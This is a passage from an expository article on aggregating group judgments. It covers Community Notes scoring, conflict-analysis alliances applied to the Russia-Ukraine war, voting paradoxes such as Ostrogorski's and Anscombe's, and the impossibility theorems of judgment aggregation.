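The full procedure also combines the results of several versions of the model, and it returns a note to "needs more ratings" if raters have not given at least two matching reasons for the verdict. After two weeks it stabilises the note's status. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, after criticism that notes appear too slowly. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran the official code on data up to May 2026, and that code still contained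 the core model.

Because the code and data are public, outsiders can check the calculation. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced it and obtained the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. This shows that the same ratings give the same verdicts. It does not show that different contributors would reach the same verdicts, which is the kind of reproducibility that Shekelle and colleagues measured for expert panels.

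### How many notes reach a verdict

Most notes never leave the neutral category. *Community Notes* (2025) compared languages and found that, in those with more than 1,000 notes, an average of 13.7% of notes reached a verdict (10.9% helpful and 2.8% not helpful). Only 5.8% of Polish notes reached helpful status. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* also puts the share of proposed notes visible on X at 10.9%. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the helpful share had broadly declined since May 2024. Ratings have also not kept up with submissions. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), submissions in the first half of 2026 were 1.59 times those of the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35%.

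Raters' dislike of the notes cannot be the main reason. *Fact-check?* (2026) counted every rating in the data that X released on October 1, 2026. Among notes written in 2026 that flagged a post as misleading, 67.1% of ratings were "helpful", and the average note had about 50 ratings, ten times the minimum. A few popular notes may account for many of those ratings, but the label "needs more ratings" is still misleading for a note like P, which needs support from the other side more than it needs more ratings. Like the panels' "uncertain", the category covers both a lack of evidence and a clear division. The model calculates a number for the note's viewpoint that could separate the two cases, but the public label does not include it.

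Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They argue that the system moderates polarising content too little by design, and that this creates risks in elections. Requiring support from both sides has this effect wherever one side is right about a divisive question. It also prevents the larger side from publishing whatever notes it likes, which it could do if the average rating decided which notes were published.

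### Rival notes on one post

Contributors might write incompatible notes on the same post, one stating that a photograph was taken ten years ago and another that a computer generated it. The overview of the scoring steps in *COMMUNITYNOTES* includes no comparison between notes on the same post. If both notes were rated "helpful", the verdicts would not strictly contradict each other, since a helpful note need not be true, but readers would see two incompatible corrections.

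If every member of a committee is consistent and votes on both claims, the majority answers to those claims cannot contradict each other, because any two majorities share at least one member. On X, different people may rate each note, so two notes may have no supporters in common. The group's answers can therefore contradict each other even when there are only two of them and every rater is consistent.

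X does prevent one kind of clash. It publishes only notes that treat a post as potentially misleading, so a note defending the post cannot appear beside one that criticises it. Raters who think a post is fine can instead mark a critical note as "not helpful" and give the reason "note not needed". On posts that users had asked to have verified, *Fact-check?* found this reason in 54.3% of the "not helpful" ratings of critical notes, compared with 29.4% for "incorrect". Such a rating is a judgment about the post, so it applies equally to every note that criticises the post, but it counts only against the note that was rated.

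## Stances of subgroups and stances on packages of issues

With thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3, the bridge committee is neutral on C, the repair, although three members accept C and the other four reject it. Each side would have a clear stance if it met separately, so a group's stance depends on whose ratings are averaged. It also depends on how the group divides proposals into issues, because members may reject a package even if they would pass each item in it separately.

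### Distances between members

Conflict analysts look for subgroups by measuring how far apart each pair of members is. Przybyła-Kasperek and Deja (2026), in *Attribute Importance in Conflict Models*, score a pair on each issue and average the scores:

- 0 if the two ratings are the same;
- 1 if the members take opposite sides;
- 0.5 if one member is neutral and the other takes a side.

Members from different rows of the bridge committee are 2/3 apart. For instance, members in the first and second rows agree on A but take opposite sides on B and C, so their scores are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3.

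Two neutral members are given a distance of 0 here, as in Yao's model, which treats them as allied. *An inquiry into anatomy of conflicts* (Pawlak, 1998) gives them 0.5. Pawlak's scoring therefore puts two members who rate everything 0 at a distance of 0.5, although their ratings are identical, and it needs a special clause to keep a neutral member at distance 0 from itself. Yao's scoring makes two members look close merely because they have ignored the same issues. This closeness reflects a kind of agreement if both decided to stay out of a dispute, but not if both were ignorant of it.

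The choice of formula changes some distances in Pawlak's Middle East table. Jordan and Saudi Arabia are both neutral on two of the five issues, agree on a third and take opposite sides on the other two. The distance between them is 0.6 under Pawlak's formula and 0.4 under Yao's. Pawlak prints 0.4 for this pair in one table and 0.6 in another, although the two countries' ratings are the same in both.

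Luo and colleagues avoid the dispute by counting only the issues on which the first member of the pair takes a side, so an issue on which both are neutral is not counted. The result is no longer symmetric. Suppose member A opposes all four issues, while member B opposes two and is neutral on the rest. They agree on all the issues on which B takes a side, but on only half of those on which A does.

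### From distances to alliances

Pawlak calls two members allied if their distance is below 0.5 and in conflict if it is above 0.5. Other models use two thresholds and treat pairs whose distance falls between them as neutral. An alliance is a set of members who are all allied with one another, and to which no other member allied with all of them can be added. Pawlak finds two alliances in the Middle East table, one of Israel and Saudi Arabia and the other of Egypt, Syria, Jordan and the Palestinians.

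Alliances can overlap, because a friend of a friend is always a friend on a single issue but not always over several issues. Pawlak illustrates this by changing two of Syria's ratings from -1 to 0. Israel and Syria are then each at a distance of 0.4 from Saudi Arabia but 0.8 from each other, so Saudi Arabia has one alliance with Israel and another with Syria. Syria also stays in its alliance with Egypt, Jordan and the Palestinians.

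Each alliance's stances come from its own members' ratings, either by averaging them or by counting support and opposition separately. Someone who belongs to more than one alliance can find that their stances conflict. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a member of two alliances rates four issues +1, -1, 0 and -1. One alliance is positive on the first two issues and negative on the last two, while the other is negative on all four. The member disagrees with the first alliance about issue 2 and with the second about issue 1.

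### Six parties to the war in Ukraine

Przybyła-Kasperek and Deja apply the method to six parties and seven issues in the Russia-Ukraine conflict. The issues are restoring Ukraine's territory, Ukrainian membership of NATO, Western military aid, recognition of Russia's annexations, a ceasefire on the current lines, security guarantees outside NATO, and Western sanctions on Russia. The researchers coded the parties' positions themselves and give no sources for individual ratings.

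| Party | Territory | NATO membership | Aid | Annexations | Ceasefire | Guarantees | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| Russia | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| United States | -1 | 0 | +1 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| European Union | 0 | +1 | +1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| NATO | 0 | 0 | +1 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| China | 0 | -1 | -1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | -1 |
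| **Average of all six** | -1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | -1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Average of the Western alliance** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | -1 | -1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Average of Russia and China** | -1/2 | -1 | -1 | 1/2 | 1 | -1/2 | -1 |

The distances give two alliances, a Western one (Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and NATO) and one of Russia and China. The largest distance within an alliance is 0.29, between Ukraine and the United States, and the smallest between the two alliances is 0.57, so any cut-off between those values gives the same two alliances. Scoring two neutral parties 0.5, as Pawlak does, would not change them either.

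The stances are much less stable. With thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3, the six parties together are only just positive on military aid. Their average is 1/3, but the Western alliance averages 1 and Russia and China average -1. The six are neutral on NATO membership, while the Western alliance is for it and Russia and China are against it.

Przybyła-Kasperek and Deja leave out Belarus because its ratings would be the same as Russia's. Including it would add a member to Russia's alliance and leave the distances between the other parties unchanged, but it would change the averages considerably. With Belarus as a seventh party, the average on aid falls from 1/3 to 1/7 and the average on recognising the annexations rises from -1/2 to -2/7. No average then reaches a threshold, so the group is neutral on all seven issues. The list of parties on the other side is also open to dispute, because the table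 counts the United States, NATO and the EU separately even though the United States and most EU states belong to NATO.

One response is to give each alliance one vote, whatever its size, which would make the average on aid 0. But for the bridge committee, this would bring back the contradiction that the neutral zone had removed. With one vote for each row of its table, A and B would average 1/3 and C would average -1/3, so the committee would again accept that the bridge is unsafe and that the money is available, but reject the repair.

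Voting by blocs can also reverse a result. *Some remarks on conflict analysis* (Pawlak, 2005) describes a hypothetical parliament of 500 members in four parties, where 240 members vote yes, 175 vote no and 85 abstain. The yes votes come mainly from the largest party, while most members of each of the other three parties vote no. If each party had one vote, the proposal would lose by three to one.

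### Groups that agree on some of the issues

Allied parties can still disagree on particular issues. Ukraine and the United States, for example, belong to the same alliance but have opposite ratings on restoring Ukraine's territory. Przybyła-Kasperek and Deja therefore also look for bi-coalitions, each consisting of a set of parties and a set of issues on which all those parties give the same ratings. They keep only the bi-coalitions that would lose unanimity if any party or issue were added. One measure of a bi-coalition's strength is its share of the parties multiplied by its share of the issues.

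The four Western parties, for example, agree on aid, annexations and sanctions, which gives a strength of 4/6 × 3/7, or 0.29. The United States and NATO are only two parties, but they agree on every issue except territory, so their bi-coalition is equally strong. Bi-coalitions can also form across the alliances. Russia and the United States both have -1 on territory, so they form a bi-coalition on that issue alone. The European Union, NATO and China form another on the same issue, but all three are neutral on it, so their agreement may mean little.

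A looser version treats a neutral rating as compatible with either side. The Western parties are then compatible on all six issues other than territory. Every party except Russia is compatible on refusing to recognise the annexations and on security guarantees outside NATO, because China is neutral on both. A mediator would still need to ask China whether its neutrality means it would accept such terms.

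Przybyła-Kasperek and Deja also score each issue by adding up the strengths of the bi-coalitions that include it, and they read a high score as a sign of relatively broad agreement. Aid and sanctions score highest, at 2.76, and territory scores lowest, at 1.45. But aid and sanctions are also the two issues on which every party takes a side and the alliances are completely opposed, so a high score reflects agreement within blocs and does not mean that all six parties could settle the issue.

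Their conclusion that territory is the strongest driver of the split between the alliances needs a similar qualification. They base it on the fact that removing territory changes the quality of the grouping most, but by one of their measures this change is an improvement. That measure is the smallest distance between the alliances divided by the largest distance within one, and it rises from 2 to 4 when territory is removed. Territory divides the Western alliance internally more than it separates that alliance from Russia and China.

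### Stances on a package

A package is a set of issues that the group takes together. The usual way to find a member's attitude to it is to average the member's ratings over those issues and compare the result with two thresholds. Over all seven issues above, Ukraine averages 3/7 and Russia -3/7, although they disagree on every issue. The averages are moderate because Ukraine supports five of the issues as worded and opposes the other two, recognition and the ceasefire. If those two were worded as "no recognition" and "no ceasefire", Ukraine would average 1 and Russia -1. An average over several issues therefore means little unless the package specifies an answer on each issue.

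Luo and colleagues solve this by describing a package, which they call a strategy, as a list of issues with a rating for each. An issue can be rated +1, -1 or 0, or left out, so seven issues allow 4^7, or 16,384, strategies, including the empty one. They then compare the strategy with each member's ratings as if it were another member. A member supports the strategy if the two sets of ratings agree on a large enough share of its issues and are opposite on a small enough share. The member opposes it if the ratings are opposite on a large enough share and agree on a small enough share.

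Suppose a mediator proposes a ceasefire on the current lines, security guarantees outside NATO and no recognition of the annexations. For both shares, let the low threshold be 1/3 and the high threshold 1/2.

| Party | Share of agreement | Share of conflict | Attitude to the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2/3 | 1/3 | supports |
| Russia | 1/3 | 2/3 | opposes |
| United States | 2/3 | 0 | supports |
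| European Union | 1/3 | 0 | neutral |
| NATO | 2/3 | 0 | supports |
| China | 1/3 | 0 | neutral |

Ukraine counts as a supporter even though it rates the ceasefire -1. Luo and colleagues write a strategy as a list of parts joined by a logical "and", which means that anyone who rejects one part rejects the whole. Their test instead counts the parts and weights them equally. That suits parties willing to trade one concession for another, but it can badly misjudge a party that finds one part unacceptable.

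### Why the order of steps matters

If every member has rated every issue, the group's average on a package is the same whether one first averages each member's ratings over the issues or each issue's ratings over the members. Either way, the result is the sum of all the ratings divided by their number. However, applying thresholds to the first set of averages before averaging again can change the result.

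*Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints* (Grandi, 2012) gives the following ratings by five members. Here the three issues are separate proposals, and any combination of answers is possible.

| Member | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1/3 |
| 2 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1/3 |
| 3 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1/3 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
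| **Average** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Under simple majority, every issue passes by three votes to two. But if the members vote on all three issues as a package, and each supports it only when they like more than half of it, the package fails by three votes to two. Averaging gives 1/5 whether it is done over members or issues first, so the reversal comes from rounding. Members 1, 2 and 3 are only mildly against the package, at -1/3, but their votes count as full opposition.

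This is the *Ostrogorski paradox*. Grandi traces it to a 1902 work in which Ostrogorski criticised representation through parties and favoured more direct forms of democracy. Rae and Daudt named it in 1976. In its usual form, the package is a party's programme. One party supports all three proposals, the other opposes them all, and members vote for the party they agree with on most issues. The opposing party then wins, although a majority disagrees with it on every issue.

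Whoever decides what goes into a package can exploit this. Suppose the first package contains only issues 1 and 2. Members 4 and 5 support it, member 3 opposes it, and members 1 and 2 are neutral because they like one issue and dislike the other, so it passes by two votes to one. Adding issue 3, which a majority also supports, makes the package fail.

A neutral zone helps in this case. With thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3, all three issues become neutral, and so does the package if it inherits their stances. If each member forms a stance on the package first, three are negative and two positive, an average of -1/5, which is also neutral. But the same thresholds fail on a smaller table with the pattern of the bridge committee, one member for each row:

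| Member | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Average | Member's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | positive |
| 2 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1/3 | negative |
| 3 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1/3 | negative |
| **Average** | 1/3 | 1/3 | -1/3 | 1/9 | |
| **Group's stance** | positive | positive | negative | | |

Averaging all nine ratings gives 1/9, so the group is neutral on the package. Averaging the group's three stances on the issues gives 1/3, so the group is positive. Averaging the three members' stances gives -1/3, so the group is negative. The same ratings and thresholds produce all three stances, depending on when the group applies the thresholds.

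A group can avoid the conflict by applying thresholds only once, at the end, but this assumes that ratings are comparable across issues as well as members. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the group will do with the result. Voting on the issues makes sense if the group can carry out each proposal separately, but members' attitudes to a whole treaty matter more if the group must accept or reject it as a whole.

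### A majority that keeps losing

In the table with five members, members 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. A majority of the members therefore loses on most issues, although every decision follows the majority. This is *Anscombe's paradox*, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

The Ostrogorski and Anscombe paradoxes often occur together but are different. The table with three members shows an Ostrogorski paradox, because two of the three issues pass under simple majority while two of the three members dislike most of the package. But the third issue fails, as members 2 and 3 wish, so every member is on the winning side of two of the three issues and Anscombe's paradox does not arise.

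Thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3 do not rule out Anscombe's paradox. Suppose nine members rate five issues. Four members support every issue. The other five each oppose three issues and support two, in a rotating pattern that gives every issue three opponents. Every issue passes by six votes to three, an average of exactly 1/3, yet five of the nine members lose on three of the five issues.

Thresholds of -1/2 and +1/2 prevent more than half of the members from losing on more than half of the issues that the group decides. A lead of half the group leaves at most a quarter of the members on the losing side of any decided issue, so at most a quarter of all the ratings on those issues can be on the losing side. If more than half of the members lost on more than half of those issues, more than a quarter of the ratings would be on the losing side. However, many issues may stay neutral under these thresholds.

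### A combination that nobody chose

The group's stances on separate issues may also form a combination that no member holds. If three members rate three issues (+1, -1, +1), (-1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, -1), each issue passes by two votes to one, but nobody voted for all three. This is the *paradox of multiple elections*. Grandi points out that the result is a clear failure if the issues are projects and the budget covers only two of them, because the group exceeds the budget even though each member stays within it.

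Grandi and Pigozzi's *On Compatible Multi-issue Group Decisions* reproduces a larger example by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in which 52 people vote yes, vote no or abstain on three issues. Each issue passes by 20 votes to 16, with 16 abstentions, but nobody votes for the winning combination of three yeses. The two most popular combinations are three noes and three abstentions, with five votes each. The winning combination still has partial support, because 24 people vote yes on two of the issues, and 12 of them abstain on the third instead of voting no.

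When there are many issues, the winning combination is likely to have no exact supporter. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations, and the members of a committee of seven can hold at most seven of them. In the Russia-Ukraine table, no Western party's ratings all match the Western alliance's stances. The stances of all six parties together happen to match NATO's ratings.

The lack of a supporter is more worrying when members care about how the issues fit together. Grandi and Pigozzi imagine a voter choosing a committee of three from ten candidates. The voter's favourite committee is candidates 1, 2 and 3, but the voter thinks that 1 and 2 could not work with candidate 4. A committee of 1, 2 and 4 shares two members with the favourite committee but is the voter's last choice. Separate ratings of each candidate cannot record this incompatibility.

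Grandi and Pigozzi therefore distinguish the consistency of a result from its compatibility with what the members submitted. An inconsistent result cannot guide a decision, while members who find a result incompatible with their views may refuse to carry it out or take responsibility for it. One of their tests requires the result to match at least one member's complete set of answers, and a stricter version requires it to match those of some minimum number of members. Another test, for groups that allow abstentions, requires that the result never take the opposite side to any member on an issue. Ukraine and Russia have opposite ratings on every issue, so for the six parties, only neutrality on all seven issues would pass this last test.

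## The impossibility theorems and what they assume

The bridge committee's majority answers contradict each other, although no member's answers do. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that when issues are linked as the bridge statements are, no rule can decide each issue separately, treat all members alike and all answers alike, and always give complete and consistent answers. Later theorems place weaker conditions on the rule but require stronger links between the issues. The only rules that meet their conditions are dictatorships, under which the group always adopts the answers of one fixed member.

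### The conditions on the rule

The theorems concern yes-or-no answers. Let Jᵢ be the set of answers that member i accepts, such as {A, not B, not C}, and let J be the group's set. A rule turns J₁, ..., Jₙ into J. Below, p and q stand for any answers, positive or negative, and J′ is the group's set when the members hold J₁′, ..., Jₙ′ instead.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works whatever complete and consistent answers the members give | J exists for every such J₁, ..., Jₙ |
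| Collective rationality | The group's answers are always complete and consistent | J is consistent and contains p or not p, for every p |
| Unanimity | The group adopts any answer that all members accept | if p ∈ Jᵢ for all i, then p ∈ J |
| Independence | The group's answer on an issue depends only on the members' answers on that issue | if p ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ p ∈ Jᵢ′ for all i, then p ∈ J ⇔ p ∈ J′ |
| Systematicity | Independence, and the same test for every answer | if p ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ q ∈ Jᵢ′ for all i, then p ∈ J ⇔ q ∈ J′ |
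| Monotonicity | Extra support never makes the group drop an answer | if p ∈ J and a further member comes to accept p, then p ∈ J′ |
| Anonymity | Members count equally | reordering J₁, ..., Jₙ leaves J unchanged |
| Dictatorship | The group copies one fixed member | for some fixed i, J = Jᵢ always |

Independence means deciding issue by issue. Universal domain covers only members who answer every question, so nobody is neutral. Accepting neutral ratings as well does not by itself exempt a rule from the theorems, because the rule must still handle tables with no neutral ratings.

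### List and Pettit's theorem

Suppose the issues include two separate statements together with "both are true", "at least one is true" or "if the first, then the second". As List restates the 2002 theorem, no rule for such issues satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, systematicity and anonymity at once.

The proof is short for the bridge statements. Suppose that three of seven members accept all three statements, one accepts only A, one accepts only B, and two reject everything. Four members accept A, four accept B, and four reject C. Under anonymity, only the number of members behind an answer can matter, and under systematicity, the same number must have the same effect on every answer. The group must therefore accept all of "A", "B" and "not C", or none of them. Accepting all three answers is the familiar contradiction. Accepting none means rejecting A and B but accepting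 C, which also violates the link.

The same pattern works for any odd number of members, starting at three. With an even number, a single statement that splits the group in half is enough, because "A" and "not A" then have equal support and the group would have to accept both or neither.

The impossibility depends mainly on systematicity, which is hard to defend. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, finds little to recommend it except that many voting rules satisfy it. Without it, the bridge committee can avoid the impossibility by accepting a statement only if all seven members accept it, and rejecting it otherwise. This rule decides issue by issue, treats members equally, respects unanimity and always gives consistent judgments on A, B and C. With the committee's actual ratings, it rejects all three statements. But it lets one member commit the group to the view that the bridge is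 safe when the other six think it is dangerous.

Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, report that with the bridge link, the only rules that satisfy independence and unanimity are those that require all members, or all members of some fixed subgroup, to agree.

For rules that treat members equally, one can check this with arithmetic. Suppose a group of seven needs a members to accept A, so that rejecting it takes 8 - a, and define b and c likewise for B and C. To stop the group from accepting C while rejecting A or B, c must be at least as large as both a and b. To stop it from accepting A and B while rejecting C, a + b must be at least 7 + c. Since a is no larger than c, b must be at least 7. By the same reasoning, a must be at least 7, so all three thresholds are 7.

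### Links that force dictatorship

Besides universal domain and collective rationality, the stronger theorem assumes only independence and unanimity. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that only dictatorships satisfy these conditions if the links between issues meet two requirements. Dokow and Holzman proved the same result and its converse, that with three or more members some non-dictatorial rule satisfies the conditions whenever either requirement fails.

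The main requirement is that the issues are *totally blocked*, or path-connected. An answer p leads to an answer q if p implies q with the help of other answers on the list. More precisely, some minimal inconsistent set must contain both p and not q. For example, accepting A leads to accepting C because A and B together imply C. The issues are totally blocked if a chain of such steps runs from every answer to every other answer, including its own opposite.

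The bridge statements fail this test. Rejecting A leads to rejecting C, and rejecting C leads to rejecting A (given B), but no rejection leads to an acceptance. This makes possible the rule under which accepting a statement requires a unanimous vote and rejecting it requires only one vote.

The result changes if the agenda includes a fourth statement D, that the bridge is unsafe or the money is available (or both). Someone who accepts D and rejects A must accept B, so rejecting one statement can now force the acceptance of another. Dokow and Holzman show that four statements linked in this way are totally blocked, which leaves only dictatorships. The unanimity rule fails on the committee's ratings. All seven members accept D, but neither A nor B has unanimous support, so the group would hold that at least one of them is true and reject both.

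Letting members vote on the link has the same effect, as Mongin shows for the court case. If members also vote on the rule "repair if and only if unsafe and affordable", a member who rejects both the rule and the repair must think that the bridge is unsafe and the repair is affordable.

Preference rankings pass the test too. Three options x, y and z give three yes-or-no issues (x over y, y over z, x over z). Of the eight combinations of answers, six are rankings and two are cycles. Preferring x to y leads to preferring x to z, given y over z, and to preferring z to y, given z over x. Further steps of this kind connect every answer to every other. It follows that with three or more options, every rule that compares options pair by pair and respects unanimity is a dictatorship, which is a version of Arrow's 1951 theorem.

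The other requirement is easier to meet. Some minimal inconsistent set must become consistent when an even number of its answers are reversed. In the bridge example, reversing A and B in {A, B, not C} gives three rejections, which are consistent. The requirement fails only when every link concerns whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Suppose a third statement E holds exactly when A and B are both true or both false. One member accepts all three statements, another accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. Majority voting accepts A and B but rejects E, which is a contradiction. A parity rule, which accepts a statement if an odd number of members accept it, rejects A and B and accepts E, which is consistent. But it rejects A because two members accept it, and would accept A if only one did. Dokow and Holzman call this escape from dictatorship narrow and unattractive. *Impossibility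 Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (Szegedy and Xu, 2018) proposes a stricter definition of non-dictatorship that excludes such cases.

Monotonicity directly excludes parity rules, so a theorem that assumes monotonicity can drop the requirement about even numbers. List sets out the resulting trade-offs. All four rows assume universal domain and collective rationality.

| Links between the issues | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain |
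|---|---|---|
| a minimal inconsistent set of three or more | systematicity, monotonicity | dictatorships |
| the same, plus the even-number requirement | systematicity | dictatorships, and rules that always reverse one member's answers |
| totally blocked | independence, unanimity, monotonicity | dictatorships |
| totally blocked, plus the even-number requirement | independence, unanimity | dictatorships |

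The three bridge statements fall under the first two rows only. Rankings fall under all four.

### Why decisive coalitions shrink to one member

The proof tracks which coalitions are decisive. A coalition is decisive for an answer if the group gives that answer whenever the coalition's members, and nobody else, give it. Independence guarantees that nothing else in the table affects whether the group gives that answer. By unanimity, the whole group is decisive, and a coalition with no members is not.

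Rankings of x, y and z show the steps. S and T are coalitions, and each ranking runs from best to worst.

| Step | Members | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| From one answer to another | S | x, y, z |
| | everyone else | y, z, x |
| Supersets (T contains S) | S | z, x, y |
| | the rest of T | z, y, x |
| | everyone else | y, z, x |
| Intersections | members of both S and T | x, y, z |
| | members of S only | z, x, y |
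| | everyone else | y, z, x |

Suppose S is decisive for "x over y". With the rankings at the top of the table, the group prefers x to y because S does, and y to z because everyone does. It must therefore prefer x to z. Only S holds that preference, so S is also decisive for "x over z". Because the issues are totally blocked, repeating this argument shows that a coalition decisive for one answer is decisive for every other, so the same coalitions are decisive on every issue. Completeness requires the group to side with either a coalition or the rest of the group when they disagree, so exactly one of the two is decisive.

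Any larger coalition T that contains S is also decisive. With the rankings for supersets, the group prefers x to y because S is decisive, and z to x because everyone does. The group must therefore prefer z to y, a preference held by exactly the members of T.

Now let S and T both be decisive. In the last set of rankings, the members who prefer x to y are exactly S, and those who prefer y to z include all of T. The group therefore prefers x to y and y to z, so it must prefer x to z. Only the members in both S and T prefer x to z, so the overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive.

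Majority voting fails at this point. In the bridge committee, five of the seven members accept A and five accept B, but only the three who accept both accept C. Consistency would require those three to be decisive, but they are not a majority.

Since overlaps of overlaps are also decisive, the members common to all decisive coalitions form the smallest decisive coalition. Suppose it included two members, Ann and Ben. Either Ann alone or everyone except Ann would be decisive, but neither coalition contains both Ann and Ben, as every decisive coalition must. The smallest coalition therefore has one member. By the step about supersets, every coalition that includes this member is decisive, so the group always gives that member's answers.

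If the group may leave issues open but must still accept whatever follows from its answers, everything except this last argument still holds, and the smallest coalition can have several members, who form an oligarchy. The argument also needs a finite group, because infinitely many coalitions may have no member in common. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) applies the dictatorship and oligarchy theorems to vague statements, with perspectives in place of voters, and extends some of the theorems to infinitely many perspectives.

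### When majority voting is safe

Majority voting always gives consistent results on some sets of linked issues. Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I*, give a test of consistency for any monotonic issue-by-issue rule, called the Intersection Property. For each answer in a minimal inconsistent set, we choose any coalition large enough to carry that answer. The rule is consistent if and only if the chosen coalitions always have a member in common. The group can then never accept every answer in the set, because the common member would have to accept them all too, which a consistent member cannot do.

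Any two majorities share at least one member, but three majorities may have no member who belongs to all of them. With an odd number of members, majority voting is therefore guaranteed to give consistent answers exactly when no minimal inconsistent set has more than two answers. The clinical scenarios that expert panels rate, which are ordered by how strong the case for treatment is, meet this condition.

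Nehring and Puppe also describe the limit geometrically. The permitted combinations of answers form a *median space* if the issue-by-issue majority of any three of them is also permitted. Majority voting then always gives a permitted combination for any odd-sized group. The combinations permitted for the bridge statements do not form a median space, because the majority of "all three", "only A" and "only B" is "A and B but not C", which is not permitted.

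The limit depends on how the group divides the question into issues. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, give an example with rankings that allow ties. Instead of comparing options in pairs, members can say which sets of options form the bottom of their ranking. Someone who ranks x first, y second and z third has the bottom sets {z}, {y, z} and {x, y, z}. Two bottom sets clash only if neither contains the other, so every clash involves two answers and majority voting is consistent. For the 20 people whose pairwise majorities formed a cycle, no bottom set except the full one gets a majority, so the group ranks all three options equal, which is consistent but uninformative. Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to decide whether this solves Arrow's problem.

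The same limit applies to medians. When an odd number of members rate an issue, the median is at or above a given cut-off, such as 0, exactly when a majority of the ratings are. Taking the median therefore amounts to a majority vote on each cut-off. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, illustrate the problem with three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two.

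| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | Total output (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert multiplies correctly, but multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives a total of 2,756 billion instead of 2,900 billion. Averaging the same figures also gives inconsistent results. Dietrich and List prove that the problem is general. If a minimal inconsistent set covers more than two issues, no issue-by-issue rule can always be consistent, treat members equally, treat any two rival sets of answers equally, and keep its result when another member changes their answers to match it.

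On a scale with more than two levels, even two issues can clash. If the only permitted pairs of ratings are (-1, -1), (0, +1) and (+1, 0), and three members each hold a different pair, the medians are 0 and 0, which is not a permitted pair. When the ratings are treated as votes on cut-offs, the clash involves three answers ("the first rating is at least 0", "the first is at most 0" and "the second is at most 0"), so it is consistent with Nehring and Puppe's limit.

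Majority voting can also be safe when the members' disagreements follow a certain pattern. List describes groups whose members can stand in a line so that, on each issue, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, who is consistent. The bridge committee cannot be lined up this way. The members who accept only A and those who accept only B would have to stand at opposite ends, which puts the supporters of the repair in the middle, with opponents on both sides. If the two members who accept only B rejected everything instead, the line would exist, and the majority would accept only A, as the fourth member in the line does. A group that relies on this pattern gives up universal domain, because its rule works only while its members disagree along one dimension.

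### The case for deciding issue by issue

Issue-by-issue rules need little information, and most voting in practice works this way. Nehring and Puppe add that the results do not depend on the order of the issues. Mongin mentions a related protection against whoever sets the agenda, who cannot change the verdict on one statement by adding or removing others.

The most discussed argument concerns manipulation. A member can manipulate a rule if the group's answer on some issue differs from their own and they could make it match by submitting a false report. For yes-or-no issues, Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that a rule is immune to this if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity.

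When the bridge committee votes only on A and B, both pass by five votes to two and the repair goes ahead. The two members who accept A but reject B oppose the repair. If both pretend to think the bridge is safe, A fails by four votes to three and the repair does not go ahead. In a committee with one member from each row of the table, one member could do this alone. When the committee votes on C separately, a false answer about A has no effect on C.

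In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II*, Nehring and Puppe (2005) find that only dictatorships are immune to manipulation on totally blocked issues. Their result generalises a 1970s theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite about elections with three or more candidates. Dietrich and List's 2026 version covers ratings with many levels. Once three issues are linked, any rule that is always consistent, treats members equally and treats rival sets of answers equally can be manipulated.

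### The case against

An issue-by-issue rule ignores relevant information. Dietrich and List ask why the group's estimate of total output should depend only on the experts' estimates of that figure, when their estimates of its two components seem just as relevant. The bridge committee's votes on the danger and the money are evidence about whether to repair, but under independence the group cannot use them to decide that issue.

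Each member's vote on C already reflects that member's own views on A and B, but those views may be mistaken. If a member rejects C because they think the money is lacking, and the group has concluded that it is there, counting that vote against C gives weight to a reason the group has rejected.

The protection against manipulation is also limited, because it covers each issue only on its own. Suppose the committee tells an official that the bridge is unsafe, that the money is available and that the city should not repair it. To act on these answers, the official must disregard one of them. Members who can guess which answer the official will disregard have a reason to take that into account when they vote. Mongin cites work by Cariani, Pauly and Snyder showing that, even under independence, the language chosen to phrase the issues can influence the group's judgment.

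Members who have an opportunity to manipulate the result also do not always take it. Dietrich and List point out that members need to know a good deal about the others' judgments to exploit the opportunity, and that they may care about telling the truth. Independence therefore looks like the assumption to relax when members are experts with little stake in the result. It has greater advantages when the members are rival parties who know one another's positions.

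### How often majorities clash

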